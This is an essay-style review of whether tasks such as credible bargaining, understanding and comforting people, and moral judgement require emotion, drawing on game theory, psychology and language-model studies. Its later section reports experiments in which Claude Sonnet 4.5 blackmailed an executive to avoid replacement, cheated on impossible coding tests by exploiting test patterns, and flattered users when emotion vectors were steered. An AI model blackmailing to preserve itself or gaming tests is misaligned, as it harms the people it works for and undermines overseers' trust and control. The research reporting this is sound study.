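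Another method is delegation. A seller can send a lawyer to a negotiation with authority to accept only $4 million or more. The lawyer cannot go lower, however reasonable the buyer's arguments are. This fails if the buyer knows that the lawyer can call the seller for new instructions.

A more unusual possibility comes from *Program Equilibrium* (2004), in which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games where each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players have 100 points each and can either keep them or give them to the other player, who receives double. If both give, each ends up with 200, and if both keep, each has 100. If only one gives, the giver has nothing and the other has 300. Keeping the points leaves a player 100 better off whatever the other does, so two selfish players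 both keep them and end up with 100 each instead of 200.

Now suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, give. Otherwise, keep." The programs match, so both give, and each player gets 200. If one player submits a different program to try to get 300, the other program keeps its points, and the player who switched gets at most 100. Neither player can gain by switching, so each can believe the other's promise to cooperate, even if neither would feel guilty about breaking it and they will never deal with each other again.

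A single extra space in the other program's text would stop this program from cooperating. Later researchers designed programs that instead try to prove how the other will act. A greater practical problem is that each side must be sure the program it reads is the one that will run. Someone could publish a cooperative program and secretly run another, much as a person might fake a blush. And the text of a large neural network is a list of billions of numbers, from which nobody can yet reliably predict what the network will do in a negotiation. Code can also support ruthless bargaining. A proposer's program could offer $1 to every responder, however the responder is programmed, in the hope that responders will adapt to it.

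### Whether a fixed rule is a kind of anger

A vending machine that charges $2 for a drink will not sell it for $1.90, even if the drink cost its owner 50 cents and the sale would make a profit of $1.40. Customers don't try to bargain because they know the machine will never accept less. In the ultimatum game, a program that rejects every offer below $4 would be just as effective against a proposer who knew about it.

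Such a rule has the strategic effect that Frank attributes to anger, but otherwise has little in common with it. Goldenberg and Gross's definition of emotion requires reorganised attention and faster decisions, and the vending machine has neither. It also does not judge that the customer has wronged it, a judgement Vaidya considers essential to anger. Anger is usually more selective than such a rule. Healthy people in Moretti and colleagues' experiment were more willing to accept a bad offer from a computer than from a person, presumably because a computer choosing at random does not mean to cheat anyone.

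A programmer could make the rule more selective by having the machine estimate whether the proposer meant to exploit it, lower its demand after an apology, and remember who had treated it badly. With enough such additions, it would be reasonable to call the resulting state functional anger. But the simple rule already makes the threat believable, so the threat's credibility doesn't depend on the resemblance to anger.

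### Reasoning and cooperation in language models

If reasoning without social emotion leads to selfishness, a machine that reasons more might cooperate less. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested this with economic games. In its public goods game, four players each have 100 points, which they can keep or contribute to a common fund. The experimenters double the fund and divide it equally among the players. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back, but if all four contribute, each ends up with 200.

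OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. When the researchers had it write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in 33%. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced cooperation by 57.7%. Li and Shirado then compared five pairs of models from 2024 and 2025, each pair consisting of a model that answered directly and one designed to reason first. The table gives the number of times in 100 that each cooperated, first without and then with reasoning:

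| Models | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96, 3 | 100, 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100, 96 | 99, 93 |
| Qwen3-30B, without and with extended thinking | 100, 0 | 64, 0 |

The reasoning models also gave less in the dictator game. In the ultimatum game, the lowest offer GPT-4o would accept averaged 10 points out of 100, and the lowest o1 would accept averaged 7. Reasoning had no consistent effect on punishment across the five pairs.

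The selfishness reduced what groups earned. Four copies of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points over ten rounds of the public goods game, while four copies of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more at first by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed, but GPT-4o then became less cooperative.

These results show that reasoning can make a group of agents poorer, but not that the agents lacked an emotion they needed. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o has more guilt or sympathy when it answers directly. Li and Shirado suggest that its generosity comes from training on human approval, and that the reasoning models may have learned to compete from training on tasks where success means outperforming others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behavior hardly changed when it reasoned, so reasoning doesn't always lead to selfishness.

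Li and Shirado's prompts didn't tell the models whether to aim for their own points or the group's. One of GPT-4o's chains of reasoning ended with maximising self-interest, a goal that the model had supplied itself. A reasoner that wanted the group to do well would have had reason to contribute, because contributing 100 points adds 200 to the fund. To cooperate, the selfish models needed a different motive or some way to make a deal. The players chose simultaneously and could not talk, sign anything or read each other's code, so the games did not test whether reasoning agents can make promises that others believe.

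### What a believable machine would need

A fair test would have an agent play many ultimatum games as responder and trust games as trustee, against strangers who can examine it before deciding what to offer or invest. The agent would be scored on the money it earns, under rules that don't refer to its emotions. Anyone who claims that emotions are necessary would also have to define "emotion" to exclude a vending machine's fixed price and a mere preference for punishing unfairness.

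The evidence from brain damage doesn't show that people who lose only emotion fail to make believable threats and promises. For threats, it mostly suggests the opposite, since the patients usually rejected more offers. For promises, it gives more support to the view that emotions are necessary, but patients who keep the money may have lost a motive, their concern for other people's welfare, as well as a capacity for guilt.

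Contracts, reputation, delegation and readable code are substitutes for emotion, and some of them take little effort. They work less well in a sudden encounter between strangers who share no institutions, such as Schelling's kidnapper and his victim. There, a facial expression that a person can't fully control may be the best evidence available. But this advantage depends on the human body, because people find it hard to blush or tremble on purpose. A robot's designer can give it any expression at any time, so even an angry robot could not prove its anger by scowling. It would need to show the other side a contract, a record of past behaviour or its code, and an unemotional robot could do the same.

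## Understanding, comforting and judging other people

Dealing with people involves several tasks, such as predicting what a person feels, helping them, and judging whether somebody has wronged them. A con artist may predict feelings very well without wanting to help, while a kind friend may help without knowing exactly what is wrong. Negotiators have to predict what will make the other side angry, and nurses, teachers and managers make similar predictions all day. People who think that intelligence needs emotion often have such work in mind, because it is hard to see how someone who has never felt grief could understand it in others.

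### An inner model of a person

*Can a System Be Intelligent if It Never Gives a Damn?* (Edelson, 1986) asks whether a system could have every cognitive ability without motives or emotions. Edelson concentrated on understanding emotions, which seems the hardest ability to have without them, and suggested that people do this partly by using themselves as models. To predict how a friend will take bad news, a person imagines receiving it and notices their own reaction. A system that understood emotions as well as people do would have to know a great deal about them, and it would probably contain a "model human" with emotions. But the model's emotions need not show in the larger system's behaviour, so the larger system need not have any. Edelson called this a relief, since we might prefer machines without emotions.

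Suppose a program advises a manager on how to tell an employee, Ben, that he has lost his job. It runs its model of Ben twice. In the first run, the news comes by email, and the simulated Ben gets angry and stops reading before the paragraph about severance pay. In the second, the manager tells him in person, and he is upset but asks sensible questions. The program recommends a meeting. The anger changes what the simulated Ben pays attention to, but not how the program compares the two results.

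This is a good reason to deny that the program is angry, but it is less clear that the program did the task without emotion. If the model's anger is a functional emotion, the computer produced one and needed it to make the prediction. A believer could say that Edelson has only moved the emotion to a different part of the machine. Edelson's distinction still matters to anyone who worries that an emotional machine would panic or hold grudges, because the program would do neither. But the sceptic still needs to argue that the program can predict Ben's reaction without producing anger anywhere. Otherwise, the program might have to upset a simulated Ben to make its prediction.

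Edelson wrote only that the system would "probably" contain such a model. A program could instead predict emotions by applying rules that link them to appraisals. It would predict relief when something unwanted goes away, anger when somebody else causes something unwanted, and pride when people reach a goal through their own actions. A program with these rules contains no model of a person who becomes angry or proud. It would make many mistakes about Ben, who may secretly have wanted to leave, but more rules and more facts about him would correct some of them.

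People can also predict emotions that they lack. SM, the woman who was not afraid of snakes, still knew that scary films would probably frighten most people. She had trouble recognising fear in faces, but in 2005 Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found that she hardly looked at the eyes, which show fear most clearly. When they told her to look there, she recognised fear as well as other people did. She went back to her old habit afterwards, so her brain damage had affected where she looked unprompted. She evidently didn't need to feel afraid to recognise fear, so her trouble with faces is weaker support than it seems for the view that people understand an emotion by reproducing it.

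### Emotional intelligence tests

Psychologists measure the understanding of emotions with tests that have right and wrong answers. In one sample question from *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, Alex is walking home from work and suddenly feels afraid. The test-taker chooses the most likely cause: forgotten office keys, the sound of laughter, a barking dog behind a fence, or footsteps in a dark alley (the correct answer).

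Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six language models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The researchers compared the models' average scores with those of the people who took the tests when psychologists first validated them:

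| Test | What the test-taker has to choose | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | The emotion someone most likely feels, or its cause | 60% | 78% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | The two emotions someone feels in a longer story | 67% | 85% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | The most effective action for someone in a bad situation | 52% | 78% |
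| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | Helpful ways to think about one's own setback at work | 56% | 86% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | How to respond to another person's emotion at work | 45% | 75% |

The models may have seen some of the questions in training, since the full lists for the first three tests are available online. This is less likely for the regulation test, whose questions are under copyright, and the models did better on that one than on any other. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, which it could not have done if it had only memorised the answers. When 467 people took the old and new versions, they averaged 62% on the old and 63% on the new. Other volunteers compared the new scenarios with the original ones and found no close match for 88% of the new ones.

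It is more doubtful that the tests measure what a nurse or friend needs. In one question from the management test, a colleague who has just lost his job starts to cry ten minutes before your meeting. You could listen until he calms down and risk being late, or cancel the meeting and take him for coffee. The answer key comes from a theory about managing conflict, but a sensible person might choose either, depending on the colleague and the meeting. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) points out that the first test in the table checks whether someone can name an emotion, not whether their next action would help. It also describes a study in which human raters looked at some of a model's "wrong" answers and found some of them reasonable.

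The human scores are imperfect too. They come from earlier studies, mostly of students and university staff, including students in Australia. People taking a test for course credit may not try very hard, but a gap of 25 percentage points is hard to explain by lack of effort alone.

Some researchers report that models are worse at "affective empathy", or sharing what another person feels. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) found that models consistently did better than people on tests of understanding, but it also used the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which asks people about their own reactions to others. A model's answers to such questions are weak evidence about whether it has any reactions. And a low score for sharing feelings doesn't matter if the task is to predict them.

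Hidden emotions are harder for language models to identify than openly expressed ones. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 480 items in English and Chinese. GPT-5 identified 60% of openly expressed emotions in English but only 32% of hidden ones, and no model identified more than 38% of the hidden ones. In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying what is wrong with it. The junior colleague answers, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models described the junior colleague as hurt, but the correct answer was dissatisfied.

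Someone who thinks this task requires emotions might suggest that people notice the resentment in this reply because they feel a little of it themselves. To support this, researchers would have to show that people do much better on the same items, and that people with blunted emotions do worse. Many readers might also think the colleague was hurt and dissatisfied.

Predicting emotions meets the first condition for a counterexample if the examiner compares each prediction with what the person later reports, rather than with a theorist's answer key. It meets the second if knowing about anger doesn't count as being angry. But SM and Elliot, who matched healthy people at predicting how social scenes would turn out, are evidence against its meeting the third, because they could still make such predictions after losing much of the relevant emotion. On the fourth condition, explicit rules can substitute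 for emotion in easy cases, and language models can in many harder ones, unless the models turn out to have emotions of their own.

### Comfort from a machine

Someone who knows what a grieving friend feels may still say the wrong thing. Lv and colleagues found a similar gap in models between understanding emotions and responding well to them. GPT-5 had the second-best score in English for recognising and reasoning about emotions, but ranked eighth of nine in emotional conversations. Kimi K2 ranked first in conversation despite scoring much lower on recognition and reasoning. When a woman described an anniversary dinner where her husband arrived late and without a gift, GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then offered a list of communication strategies.

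Even so, people tend to prefer written replies from machines to replies from other people. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked people to read ten short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from a person and one from GPT-4. In one experiment, the human replies came from volunteers at a Toronto crisis line, who are trained to support distressed callers. On a scale from 1 to 5, readers rated the AI replies 4.08 for compassion on average and the crisis workers' replies 3.47. Readers who didn't know who had written each reply preferred the AI's 74% of the time, compared with 62% for those who knew.

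*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) found a similar difference in replies to 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support. Readers gave replies by people with a background in psychology an average rating of 3.71, and replies by three language models average ratings between 4.14 and 4.20. The models' replies tended to follow a template, which a person may not notice in a single reply but probably will after writing to the same model every night.

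These comparisons favour machines in some ways. Crisis workers normally talk to callers by telephone, where they can respond to changes in the caller's voice. Longer replies also tend to be rated as more empathetic whatever they contain, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on language models. The readers rated how compassionate the replies sounded, but they were not the people in trouble, so their ratings don't show whether the replies would comfort someone who was.

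A clinical trial can measure whether symptoms improve, which is closer to the result that matters. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports a trial of a chatbot called Therabot with 210 adults who had depression or an anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), 106 people used Therabot, and symptoms fell by an average of 51% among those with depression. Participants also said they could trust and communicate with it about as well as with a mental health professional. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot reduced all three kinds of symptoms more than being on a waiting list did.

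A waiting list controls for recovery that would happen without treatment, but not for the effects of getting attention or hoping that a new treatment will work. The trial therefore shows that people got better with the chatbot, but to show that it was as good as a human therapist, researchers would have to assign some patients to therapists at random. Still, an unfeeling chatbot seems to have had a substantial effect, which we would not expect if comforting people required emotion.

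### The same words from a different author

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people in all. Participants described an emotional situation of their own and received a reply written by AI. The researchers told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Those who thought it came from a person rated it as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. The difference was largest for replies that emphasised sharing the participant's feelings and caring about them. Participants thought less of a supposedly human reply when they suspected that AI had helped with it.

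The size of this effect varies. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers rated medical advice about a quarter of a standard deviation less empathic when it was labelled as written by an AI. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found hardly any effect in an experiment on advice about a possible break-up. Readers rated the quality of GPT-4's advice 4.13 out of 5 when they thought a person had written it and 3.91 when they thought an AI had, a difference too small to meet the researchers' threshold for significance. They rated advice that a person had actually written only 3.64, even when it was labelled accurately.

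The readers in this experiment judged advice to someone else, whereas Rubin and colleagues' participants had described their own troubles. It makes sense that people care more about who is responding when they are the ones in distress.

People also tend to choose human comfort over AI comfort. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined painful events, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They then chose a reply from a deck marked "human" or one marked "AI", and both labels were accurate. In three studies they chose the human deck 57%, 58% and 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI replies higher. The difference was 0.89 points on a seven-point scale in the first study, where undergraduate assistants had written the human replies. It was only about 0.2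 points in the third, where the human replies came from crisis workers and other people selected for their empathy. Much of the AI's advantage in the first study may therefore have come from the weakness of the human replies.

### Being comforted by someone who cares

Someone who believes that some tasks require emotions could propose "be comforted by someone who cares" as an example. If caring means feeling something for the other person, an unfeeling machine fails by definition, just as it would fail to grieve sincerely. But there are at least two ways to turn this into a task that an examiner can score.

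The examiner could measure how comforted people are when they believe that somebody cares. Rubin and colleagues' experiment shows that a machine can provide this comfort if someone lies about who wrote the reply. The participants who got the most comfort wrongly believed that a person had written to them. Lying to people in distress is seriously wrong, and their comfort may turn to anger when they find out. But this is an objection to the method, and it does not show that the author of a comforting reply has to feel anything.

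Alternatively, the examiner could measure what a caring person goes on to do. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that people use genuine empathy to predict how close and committed somebody will be, and that the signal weakens when empathy takes little effort and becomes automatic. An hour of listening from a busy friend is evidence that the friend will also come to the hospital. A chatbot can produce the same words for a million people at once, so they are weak evidence of what it will do next. Making a promise believable is a similar problem, with similar solutions. A machine could earn trust by checking on someone every day for a year and calling a doctor when necessary. It would need a stable motive to look after that person, which is caring in one sense of the word, but it would not need to feel sad when they are sad.

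*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that the value of empathy does not depend only on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy for a child, for example, is valuable whether or not the child recognises it as genuine. If that is right, a machine could comfort someone as effectively as a friend and still fail to give them something worth having. As with Turkle's warning about emotional robots, though, the machine would not have failed at the task.

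So comforting people can meet the first condition, for instance if the examiner measures their distress a week later. It can also meet the second, provided that a lasting motive to help does not count as an emotion. The evidence for the third is weak. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) analysed 16,975 messages in which people tried to support someone, and found that a general tendency to feel empathy was unrelated to skill in communicating it. This doesn't show what would happen to someone who felt no empathy at all, and who might not bother to write. On the fourth condition, chatbots already substitute for people in short written exchanges. But touch, tone of voice and a shared past may all contribute when someone sits with a dying person for a night, and these studies did not test them.

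### Brain damage and sacrificial dilemmas

Judging right and wrong may seem to depend on emotion in a way that prediction does not. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) gave 50 scenarios to six patients with vmPFC damage on both sides, 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 12 with no brain damage. In one scenario, villagers are hiding from enemy soldiers when a baby starts to cry. Unless somebody smothers the baby, the soldiers will find and kill everyone, including the baby.

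The patients were more likely than the others to approve of such killings, but they differed only in dilemmas of this kind, where someone has to harm a person directly to prevent greater harm. They gave normal answers when the harm was less direct, as when a person flips a switch to turn a runaway trolley towards one victim instead of five. They also gave normal answers when the harm had little justification, as when a mother wants to kill her newborn because it is unwanted.

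The usual explanation is that most people feel a strong aversion to smothering a baby, which competes with the thought that more people will survive. The patients lack this aversion, so they judge by how many people survive. This fits their reduced guilt and compassion, but not their tendency to reject more unfair offers than other people in the ultimatum game. If the explanation is right, emotion influences some moral judgements, but people can make many others without the emotions these patients have lost.

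Two further findings give the believer more support. In 2010, Liane Young and colleagues asked patients with vmPFC damage about failed attempts to harm someone, such as a woman giving a friend sugar that she thinks is poison. The patients judged such attempts more permissible than other people did, apparently because no one got hurt. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Unlike Elliot, who reasoned about morality at an advanced level, they reasoned about it poorly. People may need emotion, or something else that the damage removed, to learn morality. However, the study described only two patients, and early damage can disturb many kinds of learning.

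### Psychopathy

Psychopaths feel little guilt or concern for others, so if moral judgement requires these emotions, they should be bad at it. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether they distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Most people, including young children, think that if a teacher allowed it, talking in class would be fine but hitting a classmate would still be wrong. Ten psychopaths in British high-security hospitals drew this distinction much less clearly than ten other patients. Surprisingly, they treated breaches of convention as if they were moral wrongs. Blair suspected that they wanted to show how well they had reformed.

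Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed this incentive in 2012. They told 109 prisoners that people consider exactly half the acts on a list wrong even without a rule against them, and asked which acts these were, so calling everything wrong would no longer help. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the rest, although higher scores on the emotional component went with somewhat worse answers. Studies of sacrificial dilemmas have had conflicting results. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser found that psychopathic offenders judged these dilemmas much as other people did. Two years later, Koenigs and colleagues found that psychopaths with low anxiety approved of direct harm more often.

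Overall, psychopaths seem much better at identifying wrongs than at avoiding them. A person who knows that theft is wrong and steals anyway has still judged correctly.

### Prinz and Kennett

The philosopher Jesse Prinz would deny that such a person has made a moral judgement. In *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), he argues that to believe theft is wrong is to have a certain sentiment, which is a disposition to feel emotions such as anger at thieves and guilt about one's own thefts. A calm person can therefore believe that theft is wrong, as long as they would have these feelings on the right occasions. On this view, a psychopath who calls theft wrong resembles an atheist who can correctly list what a religion counts as sins without believing that any of them is a sin.

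Prinz also relies on experiments in which emotions change people's moral judgements. In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust when they read a particular ordinary word. The participants then judged wrongdoing more harshly if its description contained that word, and some even disapproved of a student who had only chosen topics for discussion. But when Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the available studies in 2015, they found a very small average effect, which disappeared when they corrected for unpublished results. Even a large effect would show only that emotion can influence moral judgement, as alcohol can, and not that moral judgement requires emotion.

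Jeanette Kennett argued in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) that morality does not depend on empathy. If it did, autistic people, who often have trouble telling what others feel, should resemble psychopaths, but they don't. Many autistic people are highly conscientious and work out explicitly how to treat others fairly. Psychopaths often read people well but do not treat another person's interests as a reason to act. Kennett concluded that morality requires a concern to act on reasons, an idea that goes back to Immanuel Kant, and that a person can have this concern without much empathy.

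One weakness of the comparison is that having trouble reading other people's feelings does not mean having few feelings of one's own. Many autistic people are very upset by others' distress once they notice it. In 2010 Geoffrey Bird and colleagues measured brain responses to another person's pain and found that weaker responses were associated with difficulty identifying one's own emotions, not with autism itself. What autistic people can do is therefore poor evidence of what someone without emotion could do. Prinz can also accept Kennett's conclusion about empathy, and has argued elsewhere that morality doesn't require empathy. Anger at a cheat and guilt about cheating are emotions, but neither involves feeling what somebody else feels.

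Kennett's argument still suggests that concern for reasons can motivate moral behavior. Critics have answered that this concern is itself an emotion, since people who have it are often passionate about fairness and distressed when others break rules. Such feelings may always accompany it in humans, but a machine could be motivated by a settled commitment to giving other people's interests their due, without any passion.

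### The missing answer key

Moral judgement is hard to score because people disagree about the right answers, whereas everyone agreed that losing money in the Iowa card game was bad. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their overall consequences, would mark the patients right about the crying baby and most healthy people wrong. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person would do the reverse. So no experiment can show whether losing an emotion made the patients worse judges or better ones.

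An examiner could take the majority's opinion as correct. But then the task is to predict what people will condemn, and a psychopath or a program might do that well. Majorities have also approved of slavery. The examiner could instead ask people which answers impress them. According to *The AI interviewer*, evaluators sometimes find language models' moral explanations at least as trustworthy as those of humans, and the models even rival expert ethicists in perceived expertise. The paper also warns that the results of moral tests depend heavily on the method and wording. And an answer can sound wise but be wrong. Consistency is easier to measure, but measuring it would not rule out a judge who is consistently cruel.

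A believer might do better to choose cases on which almost everyone agrees. The failed poisoning is a good one, because hardly anyone thinks it is acceptable to give a friend what you believe is poison as long as it turns out to be sugar. With a test made up of such cases, moral judgement meets the first condition, but it meets the second only if the believer gives up Prinz's definition. If having a moral belief consists in having certain emotional dispositions, making a moral judgement requires emotion by definition. Prinz could then be right about what moral belief is without having provided a counterexample.

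The patients who excused the poisoner come closest to meeting the third condition, but their damage may also have made it harder to keep the poisoner's intention in mind, and they did as well as anyone on the other easy cases. As for the fourth, a program can take account of intentions if its designer includes a rule that trying to kill someone is wrong even when the attempt fails.

A defender of Prinz could object that the designer got this rule from people with emotions, and that a machine without them would not know how to judge a new moral question. The first person to see that slavery was wrong, when most people around them thought it was normal, may have needed horror or pity to see it. An unemotional judge might have reached the same conclusion by noticing that the usual excuses for slavery would also justify enslaving the slave owners. But to test whether judges with or without emotions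 handle new questions better, an examiner would need to know the answers before everyone else did.

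## Whether language models do these tasks without emotion

Language models do better than most people in the Iowa card game and on tests of emotional understanding, but this counts against the need for emotion only if the models lack emotion in the relevant sense. If an emotion has to involve signals from a living body, the models have none. If it has to be a conscious feeling, nobody knows how to check. If it only has to be an internal state that functions as an emotion does, the models may have some, because researchers have looked inside them and found possible examples.

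### Why training could produce emotion-like states

Language models first learn to predict text, most of it written by people, whose emotions affect what they write. An angry customer waiting for a refund will write a different email from a resigned one, so a model that can distinguish anger from resignation will predict the email better. Training could therefore produce an internal pattern for anger without anyone intending it.

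Developers then train the model to play a helpful assistant. They can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), which summarizes the company's research for general readers, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

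This is a good reason to expect models to represent emotions, but a weaker reason to expect them to have emotions. Human writing also often describes hunger and toothache, and predicting it would require representing those too.

### Finding emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such patterns in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "smug". For each one, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, without using the word or its synonyms. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each fragment of text. They calculated a vector for each emotion:

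emotion vector = average activity in stories about that emotion − average activity across all the emotions

If the activity consisted of only two numbers, which averaged (7, 6) in stories about desperation and (4, 2) across all the emotions, the "desperate" vector would be (7, 6) minus (4, 2), or (3, 4). The researchers also subtracted patterns that were common in unemotional dialogues, so that the vectors would not pick up features of ordinary text.

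They checked the vectors on other documents and found that each was most active in passages about its own emotion. They also tested messages that named no emotion, including one in which a cheerful user says Tylenol has cured their pain and asks for help getting more. In two otherwise identical versions of this message, the "terrified" vector was much more active just before the model replied when the dose taken was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg, so it evidently responded to the danger and not the user's tone. In records of the model's work, the "surprised" vector became active when a user mentioned an attached contract that wasn't there, and the "desperate" vector became active when a long programming session was using up the model's allowance of text.

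The vectors for similar emotions point in similar directions. The main difference among the vectors correlates with how pleasant people find each emotion (0.81 for the 45 words with human ratings). Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised to find this in a model that had learned from human writing.

Other models have similar vectors. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), a study of how models produce emotional text, reports that adding a vector produced text with the intended emotion in 91% of test cases. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that handle both text and images. They found that vectors derived from written stories changed which emotion a model identified in a photograph of a face.

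### Changing what the model prefers

To find out whether the vectors affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude pick one activity from every possible pair of 64. They summarised the choices with Elo scores, which chess organisations use to rank players by wins and losses. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

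Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74). The researchers then used a technique called steering, in which they added a vector to the model's internal activations while it read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. If the scores work as they do in chess, an activity that used to win half its comparisons with another would win about 77% of them with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Across the 35 vectors the researchers tested this way, those that correlated more strongly with high scores before steering also tended to raise scores more when added (a correlation of 0.85).

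The vectors can change what the model chooses, but it is less clear how. The researchers added them while the model was reading about an activity, so the "hostile" vector may have made the activity itself seem hostile. A person who hears that a party will be full of hostile guests may stay home without feeling hostile.

### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The same researchers tested whether the vectors affect misconduct. In one fictional scenario, the model manages a company's email and learns that another AI system is about to replace it. It also learns that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of trials. (The final version recognised the scenario as a test too often to be useful here.)

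Another test used seven programming tasks that no honest solution could complete. In one, the model had to add up long lists of numbers impossibly fast. It could admit that this was impossible, or it could exploit a regular pattern in the test lists with a shortcut that would give wrong answers for other lists. The researchers strengthened or weakened a vector by 5% of the typical size of the model's activity:

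| Change | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Strengthen "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Weaken "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Weaken "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Strengthen "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across all seven programming tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when researchers weakened the "desperate" vector by 10%, and about 70% of the time when they strengthened it by 10%. Weakening the "calm" vector produced outbursts in capital letters. But when the researchers strengthened "desperate" on the list task, the model cheated with no sign of desperation in its written reasoning, so a composed tone is poor evidence that these vectors are inactive.

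Strengthening anger a little increased blackmail, but strengthening it a lot made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. This fits Sloman's description of emotion as a disturbance that spoils sensible plans. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so an emotion's effect on blackmail doesn't depend simply on whether the emotion is pleasant.

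The researchers also measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Strengthening "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased it, and weakening them made Claude harsher. One user believed their paintings predicted the future. Claude normally suggested a way to test this, but with "loving" strengthened, it praised the user's gift. With "calm" weakened, it swore and told the user to see a psychiatrist immediately.

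These experiments show that the vectors influence behaviour, but not that they make the model work better. For example, a model that stops blackmailing people when its "desperate" vector is weakened has hardly lost an ability.

### Whether the vectors amount to emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that internal representations of emotion concepts cause it to express itself and behave like a person under the influence of an emotion. They do not claim that it feels anything. They note that their method could also extract vectors for many other concepts, such as hunger or physical soreness. Finding a vector for soreness would not show that a model without muscles was sore, so the evidence for functional emotions has to come from how the vectors affect the model's behaviour.

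The vectors are not specific to the assistant. The "afraid" vector can be active when the assistant, the user or a character in a story is afraid. The model does distinguish between speakers, but it uses one set of patterns for whoever is speaking and another for the other party.

The researchers also failed to find a lasting emotional state. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, so the "sad" vector may be active while Claude writes about a widow and subside when the story ends. They also trained a classifier to detect a speaker's emotion even when the speaker was hiding it or talking about something else. It picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But the passages it scored highest in ordinary documents had little emotional content, so it had probably learned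 quirks of its training examples.

This is a problem for anyone who accepts Goldenberg and Gross's definition, which requires an emotion to last. Goldenberg and Gross concluded from the Anthropic results that the vectors change Claude's output but do not reorganise its attention, decision speed and motivation as an emotion would.

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that persistence may be the wrong thing to look for, because a language model can look back at earlier text whenever it needs to. A bereaved man with no memory who reread his diary every minute might be sad all day, although no single spell of sadness lasted. Similarly, in one of their experiments, a user says that their marriage has been going either well or badly, then describes an anniversary party in the same words either way. The "happy" vector stayed more active during the description when the marriage was going well.

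Whether to call this one lasting mood or many short reactions depends partly on how those terms are defined. Researchers could more easily test the rest of Goldenberg and Gross's objection by strengthening "afraid" and measuring whether the model attends to fewer things, reaches decisions in fewer steps and drops its other goals.

### Decisions after an induced emotion

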